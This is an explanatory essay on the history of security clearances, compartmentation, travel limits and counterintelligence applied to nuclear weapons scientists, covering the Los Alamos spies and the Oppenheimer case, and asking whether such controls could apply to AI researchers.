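# Surveillance, clearances and travel controls on nuclear weapons scientists, and whether they could be applied to AI researchers

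## Why states control experts as well as materials

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, and much of the secrecy involved controlling people. The Army investigated staff before letting them see secret papers, told them only what their jobs required, and housed the bomb's designers at Los Alamos, a guarded settlement in New Mexico. The Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, kept its weapons scientists in closed towns and decided whether they could go abroad. Both states kept such controls throughout the Cold War. Governments are now adopting or considering similar measures for people who develop artificial intelligence. China began restricting the travel of AI specialists in 2026, American officials are weighing security clearances for some AI research, and a draft treaty would have inspectors monitor AI researchers around the world.

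A nuclear weapons programme has to guard both material and knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis lists physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics among the things a country needs for a bomb, along with enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site. Material is easier to watch than knowledge because making it takes enormous plants, which a government can fence and whose output it can weigh. The workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

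Knowledge is harder to control than materials, and much of it has been public from the start. In 1945 the American government published a history of the bomb project that explained nuclear fission and the principle of the simplest weapon. The usual justification for still controlling the physicists is that some of what they know has never been published.

### Knowledge that stays in people

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so others can copy and use it. Tacit knowledge is skill that its owner has not written down and perhaps could not. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how, and children learn by trying. Laboratory skill is often tacit too. Dennis notes that in the 1930s, physicists often could not build a cyclotron,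 an early particle accelerator, from the published papers. They needed a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, to come and help.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 1995 article (reprinted in *Knowing Machines*) that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on skill of this kind. They concluded that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors for, say, two generations, the skill might vanish, and people who inherited every blueprint would still have to reinvent the bomb.

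Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos. The physicists who began the project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. One of them, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, advised a colleague not to join the laboratory because the bomb would be obvious once the plutonium existed. The first plan, drawn up in autumn 1942, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The work in between was mostly engineering. Plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for the simple design, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another, so the laboratory had to turn to implosion, which squeezes a core of plutonium with a shell of shaped explosives. No earlier use of explosives had required such precision, and learning to mould the charges without cracks or bubbles was a major difficulty in itself.

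MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By then American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the real explosion came within 25 per cent of it. To make up the difference they relied on what they called judgement, which older designers taught younger ones in person. A newcomer with a physics degree needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried and failed to put it all into a classified textbook. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of the argument, puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. Many of the interviewees had a motive to stress judgement, because they were resisting a ban on the nuclear tests they used to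 train it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, but add that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. Britain, which had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, took five years to make its copy. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium, so the comparison is limited, and nobody can say how long design alone would have taken them. Iraq's program shows the design problem more clearly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras from foreign companies, and it searched the open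 literature thoroughly. Inspectors later found at least five bomb designs, all primitive and none final. A shortage of skilled people had held back both bomb design and uranium enrichment.

The main objection is that a competent team can rebuild the skill for itself. The Soviet Union, France and China all did so without extensive contact with anyone who had already built a bomb. By 1995, when MacKenzie and Spinardi published their article, five countries had followed the United States in testing a nuclear explosive, and each country's first test seems to have worked. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment to find out how difficult the task was. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, chose three young physicists for their ignorance of the subject, gave them only unclassified sources and asked for a credible design, which they produced.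 But they never had to build it, so the result weakens the case for keeping documents secret more than it weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, which rests largely on the difficulty of turning a design into a bomb.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes a similar objection about material. The basic gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium, dates from the 1960s, and Kemp argues that even developing countries may now be able to make one. Kemp told MIT News that the study behind the article covered 21 centrifuge programmes and found that technology had once been a barrier but no longer was. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, draws a different lesson from two of Kemp's figures. Pakistan's centrifuge, based on plans stolen from a European company, took six years to complete, while simpler machines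 that countries developed themselves took an average of two. The stolen plans came without the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. The Pakistani machine was also more complicated, so missing skill cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the figures suggest that stolen plans are less useful without the people who drew them up, and that a country content with a simple machine may need neither the plans nor their designers.

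MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. They grant that a later team would know the task was possible, that work on nuclear power and conventional explosives teaches some of the same skills, and that a crude bomb might need less skill than the weapons they studied. Equipment can also replace skill. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once took a technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Dennis seems roughly right to conclude that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but does not stop. On that view, a state that controls its experts can expect to delay a determined rival, but not to stop it.

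### Five kinds of control

A security clearance is an official decision, after a background investigation, that a person may have access to secret information. It is the first control applied, before the person has learned any secrets. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the American programme from the Army to a civilian commission, made clearance a condition of access to nuclear information. Investigators use a person's past and associations to predict their character, and some of these predictions will be wrong. An investigator may pass a spy or reject someone harmless, and the second error is known as a false positive.

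Compartmentation limits the damage that any one person can do. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, allowed people only as much information as their jobs required. Civilian science administrators had adopted this principle before the Army took over, partly to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Quist records that compartmentation significantly delayed the project at least once, and that it allegedly came close to causing a nuclear accident at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Secrecy law also restricts people outside the workforce. The 1946 Act created a category called Restricted Data, covering nearly all information on atomic weapons and nuclear material. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official having to classify it, even if that person is a private citizen with no government contract.

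Restricted residence means housing workers where they work and controlling who enters and leaves. Los Alamos was a wartime example, and the Soviet Union made the arrangement permanent in its closed cities, fenced towns built around secret work that people needed permission to enter, live in or leave. Isolation reduces the number of outsiders a scientist meets and makes strangers conspicuous. It does little to stop an insider who can leave for an afternoon. Fuchs drove from Los Alamos to Santa Fe, handed his package to a courier and drove back.

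Limits on foreign travel range from a duty to report trips to a requirement for exit permission, which is the state's approval to leave the country. Tacit knowledge makes these limits more important. Customs officers can search a suitcase for drawings, but a designer who emigrates also takes twenty years of judgement, which no search can find. Short trips carry a smaller risk of the same kind, because a visiting scientist can answer questions or accept an offer. The limits are just as restrictive for scientists who only want to attend a conference.

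Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying by others, and it includes watching one's own staff. Agents may read mail, listen to telephone calls, follow people or question their colleagues. This continues for as long as a person knows anything useful, whereas a clearance is decided once and perhaps reviewed some years later. A mistaken suspicion can do the most harm at this stage, because the suspect by then has a career to lose.

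### Keeping a secret and stopping the work

A state may use these controls to keep its experts' knowledge from a rival while their work continues, or to stop the work itself. The same measure can serve either purpose, but success means something different in each case.

In 1940, American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission from publication. Quist thinks the most important of these papers was probably one reporting a measurement that showed graphite, a form of carbon, would work well to slow down neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The Americans built their reactors with graphite. The secrecy would have been pointless if American research had halted. The need to keep research going also limits how severe controls can sensibly be, since every barrier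 between scientists slows the state's own programme too.

Nearly all nuclear controls on people had that purpose. When governments wanted to stop a weapons programme, it was usually another country's, and they mainly targeted materials and equipment. Dennis cites Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor and the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian enrichment machinery, and mentions reported efforts to target leading Iranian nuclear scientists as a possible and "ominous" extension of the same policy. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a gentler approach, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is one of the steps by which a country could permanently dismantle its own weapons complex. Violence against a few foreign scientists and the gradual loss of a skill at home are both poor models for a law that forbids a whole profession to pursue a line of research.

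A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would need a law of that sort. Under such a ban, a laboratory that kept its discoveries secret would be a worse problem than one that published them, because inspectors would be less likely to learn of the discoveries.

Regulation of AI researchers has been proposed because controls on specialised chips, the AI equivalent of uranium, may become less effective over time. Training an advanced system takes thousands of these chips, which governments can in principle locate and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to do this and to cap the computation that anyone may use in training. The cap would weaken as methods improve, because the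 computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, according to the estimate used in the paper. Scher and colleagues conclude that the coalition would also have to restrict research into better methods, which would mean regulating researchers. They suggest that governments could draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. Most of the nuclear experience comes from programmes in which the research went ahead.

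Five questions help to show how much of it could carry over to AI:

1. Whom did the state cover? A rule for a few dozen designers is a different undertaking from one for every employee on a site, or for their families.
2. What did it restrict: access to information, publication, residence, travel, or the choice of what to work on?
3. How did it enforce the restriction, and did it depend on people's consent, on their jobs, or on guards and prison?
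4. What got through? This is the hardest to establish, since a leak that nobody discovered leaves no trace in the record, and neither does a spy whom the controls put off.
5. What did it cost, in money and delay, in talent that left or never applied, and in harm to people who had done nothing wrong?

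## The Manhattan Project and the American clearance system

The first limits on American atomic research came from the physicists doing it. In February 1939, soon after German chemists showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results from Nazi Germany. According to Quist, most of the American and British physicists were ready to accept a compromise in which they would send papers to journals to establish who found a result first, and the journals would hold the papers back. The plan failed that year because Szilard's side had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and because some Americans saw no need for it.

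The government left the censorship of fission research to the scientists. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they felt necessary, and in June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. The committee sent sensitive papers to a small number of researchers and promised to publish them eventually under their original dates. One of the papers that physicists withheld, by Louis Turner of Princeton, was about making a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, in a reactor. The arrangement was easy to accept because the field was small, authors kept their claim to priority, and several of the leading figures had fled Europe and already feared Germany.

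### Wartime security

The Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. By mid-1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, most of them building or running factories, and could no longer rely on trust among colleagues. Every employee went through routine clearance. The Army more closely investigated people whose first check raised a doubt and scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. Most workers did not know exactly what their plant was making. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, staff at one uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were given a plausible but false account of the process they were operating.

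Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security", and the Army extended it from research to almost everything. Officials divided up factory blueprints so that nobody could infer the whole from a part, and they told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. A written agreement of June 1943 named the people at the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories who could exchange information and listed the subjects they could discuss. The laboratories could exchange information on the most sensitive subjects only when Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer or a specially chosen group leader visited Chicago.

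Scientists complained about compartmentation more than about any other security measure. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had hidden the possibility of producing enough enriched uranium for bombs, and that without it "we could have had it eighteen months earlier." His claim was speculative, and he had been at odds with Groves for most of the war. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because the policy depressed him. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, is probably the most persuasive witness. In September 1945 he granted that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but he still considered the wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price" for the country.

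Oppenheimer obtained a partial exception for Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss one another's work and met for a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. The exception did not extend to people outside the site or to most of the technicians and machinists inside it. In exchange, the Army isolated Los Alamos more thoroughly than it did other sites. Censors read the mail, and residents gave a numbered post office box in Santa Fe as their address. They needed permission for private trips beyond the surrounding part of New Mexico. Well-known scientists used false names. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, visited as Nicholas Baker, and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, went by A. H. Comas.

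Secrecy extended to people who had no connection with the project. Security staff searched some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for revealing items, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. Compliance was voluntary and imperfect. For example, a Washington columnist revealed that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the censors could only ask newspapers to withdraw the story.

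The project also had its own counterintelligence force, with eleven branch offices from New York to California. Some agents worked undercover in laboratories and plants. Others formed permanent surveillance squads, equipped with telephoto lenses and hidden recorders, and followed suspects while disguised as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. Agents accompanied Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence almost continuously as bodyguards. Oppenheimer's guards were also there to keep a check on him, as Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, had proposed.

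Pash's proposal came out of an investigation of Oppenheimer that nearly led to his removal as the laboratory's director. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes in the 1930s, and his wife, his brother and his sister-in-law were former party members. In June 1943 Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." Groves cleared him the following month anyway because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project." Groves later acknowledged that no agency responsible only for security would have made the same decision. The Army made such exceptions as a matter of policy. Trained scientists were scarce, so it weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. In 1954 the civilian commission that had taken over from the Army revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing.

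### The spies at Los Alamos

Army investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage during the war, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, but could trace none to Germany or Japan. The serious cases involved the Soviet Union, an ally. In 1943 agents identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California, who were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco through members of the American Communist Party. In 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet engineer who had recruited sources at the Chicago laboratory. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. One of the Chicago suspects, a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and sent to northern Canada, had highly classified papers in his baggage. Officials confiscated the papers and moved him to the Pacific. They could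 act quickly and quietly because they did not take these suspicions to court, where they would have had to prove them.

The same methods failed at Los Alamos. Three people there gave the Soviet Union information on the plutonium bomb, and the Army did not discover any of them during the war.

Klaus Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party before fleeing to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had a report of his politics but no evidence of current activity, and Britain needed physicists, so the government cleared him for secret work. He began passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941. When he went to the United States with the British mission in late 1943, the Americans accepted the British clearance without investigating him themselves.

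Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard physics student when he joined Los Alamos in January 1944, so young that his background held little for an investigator to find. That October, on leave in New York, he offered his services to the Soviet Union, and he later described the implosion method to it. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had been in the Young Communist League, but the Army still assigned him to the laboratory, where he worked on moulds for the implosion charges. He supplied sketches of the moulds at the request of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

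American codebreakers exposed the spies after the war by decrypting wartime Soviet intelligence telegrams, in a programme later known as Venona. In 1949 the telegrams pointed to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. His confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who served about ten years and testified against Rosenberg and his wife Ethel. The Rosenbergs were executed in 1953. The telegrams also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecuting him would have meant revealing the codebreaking. The government never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, and there may have been others.

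Compartmentation seems to have limited the damage from Greenglass, whose rough drawings covered only the small part of the bomb he had helped make. It could do little to limit the damage from Fuchs, a theorist whose job was to calculate how implosion worked. Oppenheimer's exception gave Fuchs and Hall a wider view than they would have had elsewhere, but it also helped the laboratory finish the bomb, and nobody can separate the two effects.

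Most estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. In 1951, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated eighteen months or more. The historian David Holloway, who had access to Russian sources, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of in 1949. The main reason to doubt that the spies saved even that much time is that the Soviet programme was short of uranium until the late 1940s. It could not have tested a plutonium bomb before its reactor had made the plutonium, however good its bomb design was.

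### From wartime rules to permanent law

Congress had to decide in 1946 how much of this to keep. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. While its drafters were struggling to separate the two, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. The final Act automatically made nearly everything secret as Restricted Data, a rule often called "born secret" or "born classified". Quist explains that the Act left the government only the power to release such information.

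The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this rule while opening nuclear power to private companies, whose employees then needed clearances. It also let officials move some information, chiefly on the military use of weapons, into a second category. This category is now called Formerly Restricted Data, though the information in it is still secret.

The penalties depend on motive. Under the current Act, a person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The 1946 version allowed the death penalty. Someone who only had reason to believe that the information would have such an effect faces up to ten years in prison. Employees and contractors who knowingly tell an unauthorised person, without any such purpose, risk a fine. For most of them, the more realistic threat is losing their clearance, which usually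 means losing their job.

The 1946 Act also required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who was to see Restricted Data. The next year President Truman ordered loyalty checks across the whole civil service, the first such programme in peacetime. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) reports that, across the civil service, investigators referred reports on 26,236 people to loyalty boards from 1947 to 1953, out of a much larger number who had a basic check of government files. The government dismissed or refused to hire 560 of them on loyalty grounds. Another 6,828 cases ended because the applicant withdrew, and it is not known how many of these people had something to hide and how many just wanted to avoid the process. An earlier search, in 1942, led to 36 dismissals after several thousand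 complaints, and the committee in charge called that result "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended."

The government made its screening rules stricter even though screening had identified few people. At first, officials could dismiss an employee only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal. From 1951, reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty was enough. President Eisenhower's 1953 order went further and required that employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security." It also made heavy drinking, mental illness and "sexual perversion", a term officials applied to homosexuality, grounds for exclusion. According to Wulf, the administration announced that it had removed large numbers of "security risks" from government, and the public took them for Communists, although only a small percentage had lost their jobs over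 loyalty. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance on the word of people he could not question. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear programme, then became the first agency to let employees confront their accusers, with limited exceptions.

### Getting and keeping a Q clearance

The Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons laboratories, grants the Q clearance required for the most sensitive nuclear work. The main legal requirement has changed little since the 1940s. *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, normally bars access to Restricted Data until an agency has investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the department has found that access will not endanger the common defence. The FBI takes over if an investigation raises a question of loyalty, and it also handles investigations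 for certain especially secret programmes. In a declared war, the department may let people start work before the investigation ends.

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* page describes the clearance procedure. Applicants must be adult American citizens sponsored by an employer. They must pass a drug test, give fingerprints and fill in a long questionnaire on their homes, jobs, education, arrests, money, drug use and foreign connections. Investigators check the answers against police, credit and employment records, and at the higher levels they also interview the applicant, neighbours and colleagues. An official then decides the case. Bankruptcy or treatment for a mental health condition does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The department also considers other people's conduct, so an applicant who lives with someone who uses illegal drugs can expect questions about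 it.

If officials find a serious problem they cannot resolve, they send the person a letter listing each concern. The person has 20 days to reply and may ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer at his or her own expense. The person bears the burden of proving that the department should grant or restore the clearance. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to a panel. Someone who loses can ask for reconsideration after a year, but only with a genuine job offer that requires a clearance.

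Few cases get that far. A Defense Department official told a government advisory committee in March 2026 that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). His office reviews the formal statements of reasons for denying or revoking a contractor's clearance. In the previous year it had examined 1,024 of them and rejected 90, roughly one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate. That count includes only the mistakes that a lawyer could spot in the paperwork. The 98 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because people who expect to fail may never apply.

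Until recently, investigators repeated the whole inquiry every few years, but continuous vetting has now largely replaced this. Computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff when something turns up. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes, the Department of Energy now reinvestigates people only when it cannot resolve an alert or something they have reported about themselves. Decisions on top-secret reinvestigations of its contractors fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the fourth.

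*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that nearly 121,000 people with Energy Department clearances were under continuous checks by September 2026. Most alerts concern minor matters. At the Department of Homeland Security, 92 per cent were low-risk and 2 per cent high-risk. But staff have to look at all of them, and contractors complain that an unresolved alert can prevent an employee from moving to a new project. Government-wide, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Record checks are good at finding debts and arrests, but Hall had neither, so they would probably have found nothing on him.

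Cleared staff must also report their own foreign travel and contacts. Under a government-wide directive that took effect in 2017, they submit an itinerary before a private trip abroad and generally wait for approval. They also report continuing close relationships with foreign nationals and contact with anyone they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service. The Department of Energy separately requires them to report anyone who seeks unauthorised access to secret information or nuclear material. An American who travels without approval risks losing their clearance but can still leave the country, as border officers have no list of nuclear physicists to stop. The travel reports end with the clearance, which the department must terminate within two days of learning that the person no longer needs it. The duty to protect Restricted Data lasts for life.

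### Numbers, delays and costs

In 2025 officials decided 9,265 first-time cases for Energy Department contractors at the top-secret level, which requires the same depth of investigation as a Q clearance. These were a small share of federal clearance cases. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now carries out most federal background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that the agency completed about 142,800 investigations for top-secret clearances and 426,400 for secret ones in the 2025 fiscal year.

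Clearances take a long time, and official figures differ on how long. In September 2026 a new top-secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs. The investigation took 97 of those days and the decision 126. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports 60 days for high-risk investigations, down from 157, but this figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases and covers only the investigation stage. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that average times for first top-secret clearances rose between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years. *DCSA Processing Times*, a trade article, notes that GAO also checked a sample of 42 official statistics on timeliness and found 36 of them inaccurate.

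Agencies reduce the delay by letting most new staff begin work after a preliminary check. This helps less in nuclear weapons work, where the law normally requires the full investigation first. DCSA is also trying to speed up checks with AI. In June 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an official who wanted software to make very small decisions and pass them up to a human. The September averages do not yet show a saving of months.

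The government's new computer system for vetting should have been running by 2019 and is now projected to cost $4.6 billion, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had stolen more than 21 million records from the old system, at the agency that then ran background investigations. The records included questionnaires in which applicants had listed their debts, drug use and foreign relatives. The clearance system had compiled information that a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to recruit or blackmail.

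### The Progressive case

Clearances bind only people who have agreed to them, but the born-secret rule applies to everyone. In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine published in Wisconsin, over an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, had written the article to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. He had read unclassified literature, toured weapons plants with official permission, interviewed scientists and officials, and worked out the rest himself.

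The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication, as the Atomic Energy Act allows it to do. American courts almost never forbid a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a stolen secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government argued that this case was different because Congress had passed a specific law and because the harm could be irreparable. It also argued that the article was Restricted Data even if all the information in it came from public sources, because Morland had combined that information into something that met the legal definition.

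Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive* in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could end in nuclear war, while wrongly ruling against it would only delay an article. This reasoning favours the government whenever the feared harm is large enough, however unlikely. *The Progressive* appealed.

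Other people had been working out the same design. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons, described his own version in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. On 16 September, while the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The government abandoned its case the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue. Nobody was prosecuted. The appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot without ruling on the constitutional question, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own conclusions secret as soon as the citizen reaches them.

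## Oppenheimer and Qian Xuesen: controls turned on individuals

In the early 1950s American officials used security rules against two scientists who had done some of the country's most important weapons work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, lost his clearance in 1954. Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources), a Chinese-born rocket scientist, lost his in 1950. The government kept Qian in the country for five years before letting him go to China, where he helped found its missile programme. Prosecutors never charged either man with spying.

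### The charges against Oppenheimer

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to design. Its members had technical doubts and moral objections. President Truman overruled them three months later. Some of the bomb's supporters came to suspect that Oppenheimer was still discouraging scientists from working on it. These supporters included Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Commission in 1953, and the physicist Edward Teller.

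In November 1953 William Borden, who had until recently run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower told officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. The next month the Commission suspended his clearance and gave him a letter listing 24 charges. All but one concerned his Communist associations, mostly before and during the war, and his dealings with security officers. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it. He could have resigned quietly from his post as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing.

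The most damaging charge arose from a conversation in early 1943. Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that a chemical engineer named George Eltenton had a way to pass scientific information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part. But he did not tell Army security officers about Eltenton until August, and then he withheld Chevalier's name and invented a story in which an intermediary had approached three people. He named Chevalier in December, when General Groves ordered him to.

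Officials had known about this episode, and most of the others in the letter, for years. Groves had kept Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos after hearing Chevalier's name. In 1947 the FBI sent the new Commission a summary of its file on Oppenheimer, and the commissioners, Strauss among them, voted to continue his clearance. The FBI had followed him and tapped his telephone in the 1940s without finding evidence that he was a spy. Since 1947, however, Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying, Eisenhower had tightened the clearance standard, and Oppenheimer had argued against the hydrogen bomb.

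### The hearing and its annulment

A board of three heard the case over four weeks in April and May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. The Commission called the hearing an inquiry, but it resembled a trial. The board spent the week before the hearing studying the FBI's file with Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance and never saw the file. Robb questioned Oppenheimer from a transcript of his August 1943 interview, which the Army had secretly recorded. When Robb asked why he had made up the story about three people, Oppenheimer replied, "Because I was an idiot." The FBI was also tapping his home telephone in Princeton and sending Strauss reports on his discussions with his lawyers.

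There was a serious case for removing Oppenheimer's clearance even if one did not believe Borden. Under Eisenhower's stricter standard, any real doubt counted against the employee. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war about a Soviet approach, and he was still seeing Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris in December 1953. A machinist with the same record would probably have lost his job. Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, testified that he would not do so under the current standard. Teller called Oppenheimer loyal but said he would feel "personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands."

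Many of the best-known scientists of the wartime programme testified for Oppenheimer. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, objected that the charge about the hydrogen bomb put a man on trial for his opinions. The physicist Isidor Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary because Oppenheimer was a consultant, and officials who did not want his advice could stop asking for it.

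The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. Gray and Morgan found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. But they thought he had shown a serious disregard for security rules, was too easily influenced, and had been less than candid in parts of his testimony. They also called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. They accepted that he was entitled to oppose it, but believed work would have started sooner with his enthusiastic support. Evans dissented, pointing out that the Commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on most of the same facts, when he was a greater risk.

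On 29 June the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire. The majority cited "fundamental defects" in his character and his associations with Communists, but did not include the hydrogen bomb in its reasons. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, replied that nothing in the record showed Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret.

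Nobody can be sure how the Commission would have voted if Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb. The stricter rules and the shock of Fuchs's confession might have been enough to reverse the 1947 decision. But neither explains why the Commission held a hearing over a contract that had only months left. The letter of charges had also listed his policy advice as a reason to doubt him. If a clearance board can treat advice as evidence of bad character, other advisers have a reason to keep quiet, whatever the board decides in that case.

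In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Commission's decision on Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says she did so because the process was flawed and broke the Commission's own regulations. Granholm added that later evidence had exposed the bias and unfairness of the process and further confirmed Oppenheimer's loyalty. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance*, she also noted in the order that the 1954 judgment seemed to have had much to do with discrediting him. An unfair process is reason enough to annul a decision, but it leaves open whether a fair board would have cleared someone who had lied to investigators.

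### Scientists who lost their jobs

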